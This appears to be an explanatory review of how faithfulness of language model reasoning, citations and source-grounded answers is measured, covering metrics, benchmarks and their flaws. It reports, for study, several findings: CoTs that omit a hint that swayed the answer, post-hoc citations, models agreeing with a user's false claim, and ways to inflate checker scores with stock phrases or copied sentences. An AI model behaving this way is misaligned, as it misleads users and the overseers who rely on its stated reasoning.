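# Measuring whether language model outputs are faithful to their stated reasoning and sources

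## What faithfulness is and what a score of it must show

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. It may also cite passages from documents that a user or a search engine supplied. Readers tend to assume that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer and that the citations show where the facts came from. Either assumption can be wrong even when the answer is right. Faithfulness means that an output accurately reflects what it came from, whether that is the documents or the process inside the model. Researchers have built many tests of faithfulness, but the tests disagree often enough that their accuracy also needs to be checked.

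### A worked case

A museum notice has two numbered lines. Line 1 gives the opening hours, and line 2 reads, "Adults pay 8 euros; children under 12 enter free." A visitor pastes the notice into a chatbot, asks what she and her nine-year-old will pay, and mentions that a friend with a small child paid 8 euros. The model writes that the adult pays 8 euros and the child, being nine, enters free. It answers "8 euros" and cites line 2.

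*Source faithfulness* means that the output states only what the supplied documents support. This answer passes, but it would have failed if the model had added that the ticket includes an audio guide, even if the museum does hand out audio guides. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a study of systems that compress an article into one sentence, distinguished two kinds of failure, and the distinction is still used. An intrinsic hallucination misstates what the source contains, such as by saying that children pay 8 euros. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that can't be inferred from the source, like the audio guide. More than 70% of the summaries in that study contained hallucinations, a figure that is now dated, and some of the added content was factual.

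Faithfulness is separate from factual correctness, because the notice may be out of date. If the price rose last week, "8 euros" is faithful to the notice but wrong. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, labelled the two separately. Models received a brief of computed figures about a neighbourhood, and every claim they made was labelled for whether it came from the brief or from training, and for whether it was correct. A benchmark that checks only correctness cannot distinguish a model that used the brief from one that ignored it and happened to be right. In practice, the labels for faithfulness and correctness do sometimes differ.

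*Reasoning faithfulness* means that the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In the museum case, the friend's remark may have determined the answer, and the model may have written the arithmetic to fit it, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation. The reasoning would then be unfaithful, even though the text would be exactly the same.

*Citation faithfulness* means that the cited document influenced the statement that cites it. The model may instead have learned the museum's price in training and cited line 2 only because it matched. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) requires that the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most earlier evaluations checked only whether the document supported the statement.

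*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how weak the causal link between a cited source and an answer can be. The model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

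Plausibility and completeness are easy to confuse with these properties. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Completeness* is how fully the explanation covers what influenced the answer. If the notice and the friend's remark both pushed the model towards 8 euros but the CoT mentions only the notice, what the CoT contains is true but incomplete.

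Researchers disagree about whether that omission makes the CoT unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it doesn't, because a readable text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so some influences will always go unmentioned. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require a faithful CoT to be complete, meaning that the prompt should add almost nothing to what a reader can already tell about the answer from the CoT. This stricter view seems right for anyone who reads CoTs to catch hidden influences, since the omitted influence is what they were looking for. It is too strict for someone who only wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

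### Why a convincing explanation is poor evidence

The standard account comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The paper criticizes researchers for repeatedly confusing faithfulness with plausibility. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case.

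Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that nobody should evaluate faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers, because a faithful explanation should also report what caused the model's mistakes.

They also don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights the words that supposedly drove each prediction, but it actually picks random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

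The warning matters more for current models than it did for the highlighted words used as explanations in 2020. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that developers optimise language models to give coherent and helpful responses, and they cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even when its prediction was wrong.

What should an evaluator do instead? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests then in use, which they set out without endorsing them all:

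- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its prediction. It may also keep predicting a review's sentiment after someone deletes every word that carries sentiment, because it relies on what it learned in training. Their conclusion may be too strong. Repeated runs and harmless control edits can measure the first two problems, though a score from one run on one wording deserves little trust. As they admit, an answer that survives the deletion of its supposed grounds is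 itself evidence against the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Any explanation approximates the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks, and inputs.

### Two paths from question to answer

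The question can influence the answer in two ways. It can shape the CoT, which then shapes the answer. This is the *mediated effect*, which statisticians usually call the indirect effect. The question can also influence the answer without going through the CoT, because the model still has the whole prompt available when it writes its answer. This is the *direct effect*.

The definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). He describes a drug that causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The direct effect is what the drug does to the disease when aspirin is held at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what happens to the disease when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. These effects are hard to measure in people because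 the same patient would have to be observed under both conditions. They are easier to measure in a language model because an experimenter can rerun it with any prompt and any CoT. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) analysed the reasoning chain as a mediator in this way.

To see the arithmetic, change the friend's figure to 12 euros, so that the remark pulls towards a wrong answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers 12. Call the CoT that the model writes without the remark the old CoT, and the one it writes with the remark the new CoT. The formulas that Zaman and Srivastava use, averaged over many questions, then become:

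Direct effect = *p*(remark, old CoT) − *p*(no remark, old CoT)

Mediated effect = *p*(no remark, new CoT) − *p*(no remark, old CoT)

Say that *p* is 0.05 with no remark and the old CoT. Adding the remark alone raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.20. Swapping in the new CoT alone raises it to 0.45, a mediated effect of 0.40. With both changes, *p* might reach 0.80. The total effect would then be 0.75 rather than 0.60, because direct and mediated effects need not sum to the total in a nonlinear system.

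A large mediated effect does not make a CoT faithful. The new CoT could give invented reasons for 12 euros and never mention the friend. Zaman and Srivastava found something like this in three small open models. CoTs that did not mention a hint planted in the prompt still raised the probability of the hinted answer. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the CoT was more than post-hoc rationalisation, but a reader would still not learn about the hint from it. The definition in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) requires what the model relies on to match what the CoT presents as its support.

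Agreement between the CoT and the answer also proves little. In the original museum case, the arithmetic gives 8 and the answer is 8, whether the model got the answer from that arithmetic or some other way. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes this point about models that write an intermediate structure before a decision. The decision can be consistent with the structure even if the model used a shortcut to reach it. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to change the intermediate text and check whether the decision changes to match.

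### What a careful reader can label

A labeller can judge source faithfulness from the source and the answer alone. Anyone with the notice and the answer can check whether line 2 supports "8 euros". Long documents take longer to check, and two readers may disagree about how much inference to allow, but both can see the texts in question.

Reasoning faithfulness has no such page to check against, because the answer comes from an enormous number of arithmetic operations inside the model that the transcript does not record. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that researchers therefore have only proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Citation faithfulness has the same difficulty. A reader can check that line 2 supports the price, but Wallat and colleagues observe that a genuine citation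 and a rationalised one can look identical.

### Statistics for judging a score

A score is worth using if it picks out the unfaithful answers when we know by other means which ones they are. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are unfaithful, and a test flags any answer it rates as suspicious. The first two rows of the table use these 100 answers.

| Statistic | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | The share of unfaithful answers that the test flags | It flags 16 of 20: 80% |
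| Specificity | The share of faithful answers that the test leaves alone | It leaves 72 of 80 alone: 90% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random unfaithful answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one | Unfaithful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, faithful ones 0.6 and 0.1; the unfaithful one is higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far two labellers agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could | They agree on 85 of 100 cases, and chance would give 70: (85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.5 |

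An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing tests because it needs no cut-off, but anyone using a test still has to choose one. The test's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common unfaithful answers are. In the example, 16 of the 24 flags are correct, so precision is 67%. On 1,000 answers of which only 20 are unfaithful, the same test would raise 98 false alarms and 16 correct flags. Its precision would drop to 14%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

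Raw agreement can be even more misleading. Zaman and Srivastava used an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output, to decide whether each CoT mentioned the planted hint. The judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. If all three figures describe the same set of labels, only about 16% of the CoTs mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed about 84% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.2. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons on CoTs that contained none of the hint's wording, and the findings held.

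### Where the truth comes from

These statistics are only as reliable as the labels behind them. Human labels are the natural choice for source faithfulness, but for reasoning they face Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, because annotators see the CoT and not the computation. Researchers still use them for reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) checks metrics against human annotations that cover faithful and unfaithful reasoning on both correct and incorrect answers, which helps to expose a metric that only detects mistakes. The meaning of the labels took some work to establish because the benchmark's documentation and its released data disagreed about which codes went with correct answers.

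Another option is to build test cases in which one explanation should be faithful and another should not. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit what a model treats as fact, so that Rihanna is a researcher in one version of the model and a lawyer in another. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for only the first. *Diagnosticity* is how often a metric scores the faithful explanation in such a pair above the unfaithful one, and guessing gives 0.5. The method gives something close to a known answer, provided the edit changed what the model relies on. It is less clear whether success on such tidy cases carries over to a long, ordinary CoT.

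The easiest way to check a new metric is to see whether it agrees with an existing one, but this is also the weakest check. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. LLM judges found that one model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%, and the researchers tested whether their own metrics ranked the models the same way. Several did. One metric, which measures how far the answer probabilities shift when the model loses access to its CoT, found a statistically significant difference but ranked the models in the opposite order, so significance alone does not show that a metric is valid. But two models supply only one ranking, which a random guess would get right half the time. Zaman and Srivastava also dispute the standard used for comparison, since they deny that failing to mention a hint makes a CoT unfaithful.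 Two metrics may agree because both track faithfulness, or because they share a *confound*, something other than faithfulness that affects both scores.

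## Scoring an answer against its source documents

Most methods for scoring source faithfulness split the answer into claims, find the passage relevant to each claim, decide whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the results.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose line 1 of the museum notice reads, "Open 10 to 5, closed Mondays." A visitor asks for a summary, and the model writes, "The museum is open from 10 to 5 and closed on Mondays. Adults pay 8 euros, children under 14 enter free, and the ticket includes an audio guide."

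The evaluator, often a language model, first splits the answer into atomic claims. Perez defines an atomic claim as the smallest span of text that makes an independently checkable assertion. Perez's rules also separate a figure from any interpretation of it and split a list into its items. The museum answer contains five claims: the hours, the Monday closing, the adult price, the children's age limit, and the audio guide.

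The evaluator then looks for the relevant passage. This is easy in a two-line notice, but in a long document it can decide the result, because a true claim looks unsupported if the evaluator misses the sentence that supports it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against sources on the web. Its system searches for up to five rounds per claim and stops once a language model judges the evidence sufficient. It then keeps the most relevant blocks of text, up to about 1,500 words. The system agreed with human labellers on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older method that reads only search-result snippets. The test used just over 120 claims, so the gap is seven or eight claims.

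Next comes the decision. The notice supports the hours, the Monday closing, and the adult price. It contradicts the age limit, which is 12, and it never mentions an audio guide. The usual score treats both errors as failures:

Support rate = supported claims / all claims = 3 / 5 = 60%

Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They have a language model label the claims but leave the counting to ordinary code, because the small, compressed models they use as evaluators vary in their output.

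The score depends on how the evaluator splits the answer into claims. If the evaluator had kept the two prices together as one claim, the museum answer would have four claims, two of them supported, and its score would fall to 50%. Ispas and colleagues split the statement that Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879 into three claims, for the city, the country, and the year, so a single mistake about the place counts twice. Support rates from two evaluators are comparable only if both split text in the same way.

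A stricter rule passes an answer only if every claim in it is supported. The museum answer fails under this rule, and would fail even if the audio guide were its only mistake. Models with the same support rate can score very differently under the strict rule. For example, two models might each give ten answers with five claims per answer. If the first model makes one unsupported claim in every answer, its support rate is 80% and none of its answers pass. The second model would have the same support rate if eight of its answers were fully supported and two were entirely unsupported, but eight would pass.

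Longer answers are less likely to pass under the strict rule. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, a five-claim answer passes 77% of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36%. The strict rule makes sense when one false statement could do serious harm, as in a summary of a patient's records. The support rate is more useful for estimating how much of a text needs correcting.

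### Ways to decide whether a claim is supported

An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. If the first text is the source passage and the second is the claim, these outputs match the labels "supported", "contradicted", and "absent". *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) points out that the splitting and retrieval that come before this step limit its accuracy. Rewording also makes the scores less reliable. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) found that entailment scores tracked human judgements much less closely when a summary shared few words with its article.

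Durmus and colleagues proposed question answering instead. Their method hides a phrase in the summary, generates a question to which that phrase is the answer, and has a second model answer the question from the source. One summary stated that the world's oldest person had died on March 5, 1898, which was her date of birth. Hiding the date produces a question such as "When did the world's oldest person die?" A model that reads the source correctly will not answer "March 5, 1898", and the mismatch lowers the summary's score.

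Of the metrics they tested in 2020, only this one tracked human judgements on the most heavily reworded summaries. It can give a wrong score if either model makes a mistake, and it checks only what the questions cover. If an article says a player could return on Saturday and the summary says he will, the question "Who will return on Saturday?" still gets the expected name, so the metric misses the error.

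*Small trained checkers* take a document and a claim and judge whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a model on realistic factual errors that GPT-4 generated, teaching it to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. The model had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. Any such checker may fail on material unlike its training data.

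*Span detectors* read the request, the documents, and the whole answer, then mark the exact characters that lack support. They don't need a separate splitting step, and a user can see what to fix. But finding the exact words is harder than detecting that an answer contains an error. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a span detector and measured its performance on both tasks using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On one set of ordinary text answers, the detector scored 0.82 for identifying answers that contained an error but only 0.57 for marking the right characters.

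An *LLM judge* can take in anything that fits in its prompt, including long documents and detailed instructions about what counts as support. Its verdicts depend heavily on those instructions. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven prompts with each of three judges on 402 human-labelled responses. With one prompt, GPT-4o caught 2% of the ungrounded responses. With another it caught 82%, but it also rejected 39% of the grounded ones. With the prompt they chose, it caught 68% and wrongly rejected 17%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but anyone using a newer judge still has to check the prompt against human labels.

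### Benchmarks that test the checkers

Some benchmarks score checkers, and others score the models that write the answers. A high score on the first kind shows that a checker finds errors well, but it is no evidence of how often any model makes them.

RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues released in 2024, is of the first kind. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Human annotators marked the unsupported words in the outputs and distinguished conflicts with the source from baseless additions. Kovács and colleagues collected published results on how well checkers identify answers that contain an error. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.63, while a much smaller Llama model trained for the task reached 0.79. Their own 2026 detector scored 0.82, and a 2024 system called RAG-HAT had the highest score in their comparison, 0.84.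 These figures come from different papers, so small gaps between them mean little.

*MiniCheck* introduces LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that merges several existing datasets for checking model outputs against documents. It covers a wider range of text than any single dataset would.

Both collections consist of ordinary prose. But people now use models to edit software and to report what a program printed, and the "source document" for these tasks may be a code repository or a test log. Kovács and colleagues built a set of 74,285 examples for this, drawn from code, tool output, and documents such as research papers and Wikipedia pages. They started with correct answers, which for code were real fixes to problems reported on GitHub. A language model then proposed small changes, such as replacing a real function name with a plausible invented one. A program made the replacements, so the labels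 could mark exactly which characters were wrong. About half of the examples contain such an error, and the labels distinguish contradictions, unsupported additions, and fabricated references.

The retrieval problem came up here too, because a correct fix may call a function defined in a file the checker can't see. The checker then can't tell that function from an invented one. The researchers added the missing definitions to the evidence. They also reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set and kept 2,015. Most of the other labels have had only automated checks. The errors a language model planted may also differ from those that models make by accident.

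Several established checkers did very badly on the code answers:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Lynx-8B | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The first row shows the calculated score for flagging every answer. Half of the code answers contain an error, so this approach would be right half the time and miss no errors. MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the 2024 model, did no better, and the other three checkers scored slightly lower on F1. Large LLM judges reached an F1 of at most 0.70. According to Kovács and colleagues, the judges mostly flagged correct new code as unsupported instead of checking whether it followed from the request and the repository.

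The researchers' own detector reached 0.84. It has only 2 billion parameters, but it was trained on errors made by the same procedure, so some of its lead may come from recognising that procedure. The judges were weak on particular kinds of material. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.67 for identifying which characters were wrong in answers about papers, software documentation, and Wikipedia pages, but only 0.33 on tool output and 0.18 on code.

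### Benchmarks that test the models

FACTS Grounding, from Google, measures how often a model's long answers stay within a supplied document. Human writers produced 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Google publishes half of the prompts and keeps the rest private so that developers can't tune their models to the whole test. A single ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. The original version averaged the scores from three LLM judges made by different companies, because models tend to favour their own outputs.

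Before checking claims, the judges screen out answers that don't address the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. A model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report fully supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. Without the screen, a model could raise its score by giving vague answers, which make fewer claims that could be unsupported. FACTS Grounding counts answers that fail the screen as failures, so its score doesn't distinguish unhelpful answers from unfaithful ones.

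*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts from the first version but used better judges, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 with 62.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

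The company Vectara has run a public leaderboard since 2023 in which HHEM, a small trained checker, scores models' summaries of documents. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination and also reports how often each model answered at all. It has since switched to a larger, harder set of documents meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vectara's researchers, dissatisfied with existing detectors, introduced FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. FaithJudge is an LLM judge that works from a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. A second leaderboard uses it to score summaries, answers to questions, and text written from structured data.

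HalluHard, the benchmark from Fan and colleagues, asks models questions about law, research, medicine, and programming over three turns of conversation. It supplies no documents, and models must cite a source for each factual claim. The judge then looks up the source and checks *reference grounding* (whether the source exists and the citation is accurate) and *content grounding* (whether the source supports the claim). In one case, a model cited a real paper about a question set called SimpleQA and said that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the paper requires the questions to have answers that don't change over time.

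For law, research, and medicine, HalluHard reports the share of checked claims that fail either test. It samples five claims from each answer so that making fewer claims doesn't improve a model's score. For programming, it reports the share of answers that contain an invented package, import, or function call. The overall average therefore combines a rate per claim with a rate per answer, so the separate figures are easier to interpret.

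In the results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode averaged 38.2% with search and 53.8% without it. In GPT-5.2's legal answers, the rate rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, the model nearly always cited a real paper, but about half of its claims still went beyond what the paper said. Fan and colleagues partly attribute this to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Checking only that a citation exists would miss most of these errors. Even when the cited paper supports a claim, the model may have drawn the claim from somewhere else, and establishing where it came from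 requires a different kind of test.

### Where a claim came from and whether it is right

Fan and colleagues object that tests such as FACTS Grounding partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory breaks the instruction to use only the document, but many users would not call that a hallucination. A support rate gives this model the same score as one that invents a fact.

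Perez's separate labels for a claim's origin and its correctness keep the two apart. Models may use general knowledge where the brief of neighbourhood figures is silent, and crossing the two labels gives four possible results. Perez illustrates them with an invented passage about central Paris:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Could have come from the brief** | *Brief-true*: 8,440 people live here | *Brief-false*: there are over 90 restaurants (the brief lists 79) |
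| **Came from outside the brief** | *Recall*: the area is in the Marais | *Hallucination*: there are three metro stations (the brief has no transit data) |

The two kinds of error call for different remedies. A model that makes many claims contradicting the brief is misreading it, and adding data to the prompt might make this worse. A more complete brief could help a model that hallucinates often, since such a model may read well but invent details to fill gaps. Some claims labeled as hallucinations may be true, because the label also covers outside claims that nobody can verify.

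Perez tested 16 configurations of open-weight models on three cities. The user asked two ordinary questions, then asserted something that the brief contradicted. In Chicago, Llama-3.1-8B twice reported correctly that the brief listed no supermarket, but when the user then praised the area's supermarkets, it agreed in eight of ten runs. The model would have appeared reliable in a test of only the first two questions. Model generation mattered more than size. On a 30-point scale of resistance to such claims, Gemma-3-12B scored 4 and the newer Gemma-4-12B scored about 23.

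The type of error depended on the false claim. Models that accepted the claim about Chicago supermarkets added a fact that wasn't in the brief, so this counted as hallucination. In Hanoi, the user said that hardly anyone lived in the area, and many models agreed by describing the brief's 7,131 residents as a low number, which counted as brief-false. Counting only hallucinations would have shown almost no errors in Hanoi, although nearly every model accepted the user's claim.

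An LLM judge, Claude Fable 5.1, did most of the labelling, after Perez compared its labels with a human's on 2,203 claims. They agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. Merging the four labels into "acceptable" and "error" raised kappa to 0.74, so part of the disagreement was about where a claim came from. The largest group of disagreements involved general remarks, such as that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce. The human usually labelled these as inferences from the brief, and the judge labelled them as outside knowledge. It's impossible to tell from the text who was right, because the same sentence could have come from either source.

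## What inflates source-faithfulness scores, and how real gains are recognised

A source-faithfulness score may rise because a model misstates its documents less often, because it copies more of their wording, or because the checker reacts to something other than whether the documents support the output. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. Researchers have therefore tested the metrics themselves, and some have worked out what evidence a new method needs to count as a real improvement.

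### Early tests of the metrics

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, proposed five conditions that a metric should meet:

- *Boundedness*: A summary scores no lower than an irrelevant summary and no higher than a trusted reference summary.
- *Sensitivity*: The score falls as the summary contains more errors.
- *Robustness*: This holds for different types of error.
- *Generality*: The other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
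- *Human correlation*: The scores agree with human judgements.

To test sensitivity, researchers planted one, two, or three errors in reference summaries. Some metrics rose as errors were added. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, and on one-sentence news summaries its average rose from 10.61 with no errors to 10.92 with three, when the errors didn't change names or other entities. A related metric, ROUGE-L, does not change if someone swaps "increased" for "decreased" in a sentence about energy output.

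FEQA, the question-answering metric, did better on entity errors. Its average score fell from 27.9 to 15.8 when each summary contained three such errors. But on 250 model-written summaries, its correlation with the human-labelled level of error was 0.04, when a useful metric's would be clearly negative. The best of the ten metrics reached only −0.17 on those summaries. A metric that detects planted errors, which are easy to count, may still miss the errors that models make.

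Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found that differences between datasets can inflate a metric's correlation with human labels. Their benchmark, FRANK, contains human labels for 2,250 summaries from several systems and two news datasets. Annotators found errors in 92% of the summaries from one dataset and 43% of those from the other. A metric could therefore correlate well with the labels by giving lower scores to everything from the first dataset, even if it couldn't tell good summaries from bad ones within either dataset.

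Partial correlation removes this advantage. In effect, it subtracts the average for each system and dataset from both the metric's scores and the human scores, then correlates the remaining differences. After this, FEQA's correlation with the human scores was 0.00. FactCC, an entailment model trained on artificial errors, had 0.20, not far above the 0.14 for ROUGE-1, which was not designed to measure faithfulness. FactCC also did much better on one dataset (0.36) than on the other (0.07).

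After the adjustment, a metric that ranked every system correctly but couldn't separate two summaries from the same system would score about zero, even though a leaderboard needs only the ranking. Whether metrics rank systems correctly, and why, is therefore a separate question.

### Copied wording, length, and fluency

Suppose a museum notice reads, "Adults pay 8 euros; children under 12 enter free." A metric that relies on shared wording would accept the false claim "Children under 12 pay 8 euros" because every word of it appears in the notice. It would reject "Kids of eleven get in without charge", which is true, because none of its words do.

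Two measures describe how *extractive* a text is, meaning how far it copies the wording of its source. *Coverage* is the share of its words that appear in the source, and *density* is the average length of the passages it copies. The false museum sentence has a coverage of 100% and a density of 3, because it consists of two copied three-word passages.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared how well density and two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, track human ratings of 16 summarization systems. DAE checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in a summary. Density alone tracked the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC. Both trained metrics correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. For DAE, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38.

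Copying is a reasonable clue when systems differ widely in how much they copy, since a copied sentence is usually faithful. The clue is useless for comparing systems that copy about the same amount. Durmus and colleagues measured how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems, first across all 16 and then within a group that people rated as faithful and that copied relatively little:

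| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

The first three metrics did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time, on the systems that developers most wanted to compare. The metric in the last row was trained on the same kind of data as FactCC. During training, a second component was trained to predict a summary's density from the model's internal representation, and the researchers adjusted the model to make that prediction fail. The resulting metric did better in both columns, although 59% is still a weak basis for choosing between two systems.

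Durmus and colleagues also examined length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one set of conversations, a simple combination of the two tracked human ratings of response quality better than any of three trained metrics did. Those ratings measured how good a reply seemed, not whether a source supported it. For replies meant to draw on Wikipedia, copying was again the main concern. Coverage and density, which measure copying, each agreed with human judgements of support better than two trained metrics did.

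### Harmless edits and empty sentences

Newer checkers appear to have the same weakness. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics, including MiniCheck and an LLM judge built on GPT-4o-mini. They trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and hard if it was confident and wrong. Every metric did best on the easy summaries and struggled on the hard ones.

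This test is somewhat unfair to the metrics. The hard group consists of cases where surface features predict the wrong label, so a metric that uses them at all will do badly there. The group may also include summaries that people mislabelled. Still, the result shows that a checker's average accuracy depends on how many easy cases its benchmark contains.

A more direct test scores a summary containing an error, then scores it again after a person has corrected the error with as few changes as possible. The score should rise after the correction and stay about the same after a harmless rewrite. Scores from QuestEval, a metric based on question answering, barely changed after the corrections. MiniCheck and another trained metric often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". GPT-4 wrote the rewrites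 that were meant to be harmless, and a few may have introduced real errors.

Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary also greatly raised its score on most of the metrics. In many cases, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. A support rate rises because the copied sentence counts as another supported claim. The museum summary, with three supported claims out of five, scores 60%. If it also copied a sentence from the notice as a new claim, it would score four out of six, or 67%, with both errors still in place. The strict rule, which fails any answer with an unsupported claim, doesn't have this problem.

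Phrases with no content can also raise scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses". On four of the metrics, including MiniCheck, that phrase alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries it replaced. Appending a stock phrase to a real summary added 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. In one example, which they picked because it was extreme, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

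The LLM judge was the most reliable of the six. It gave corrected summaries higher scores, and the stock phrases hardly affected its scoring, but it sometimes used its own knowledge in place of the source.

### Judges that apply the wrong standard

Ramprasad and Wallace tested a GPT judge on Wikipedia articles that other researchers had altered to support false claims. The judge scored a summary that repeated the false claim, which the altered article supported, and one that gave the true version, which the article did not support. A judge of source faithfulness should prefer the first summary, but the GPT judge scored the second higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

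The three per cent rate is low, but it includes only complete reversals. The gap between the judge's scores for supported and unsupported summaries also shrank, so a judge with a fixed pass mark could err more often than that. The risk is greatest when documents differ from what the judge learned in training, as with fiction, recently updated facts, and disputed claims.

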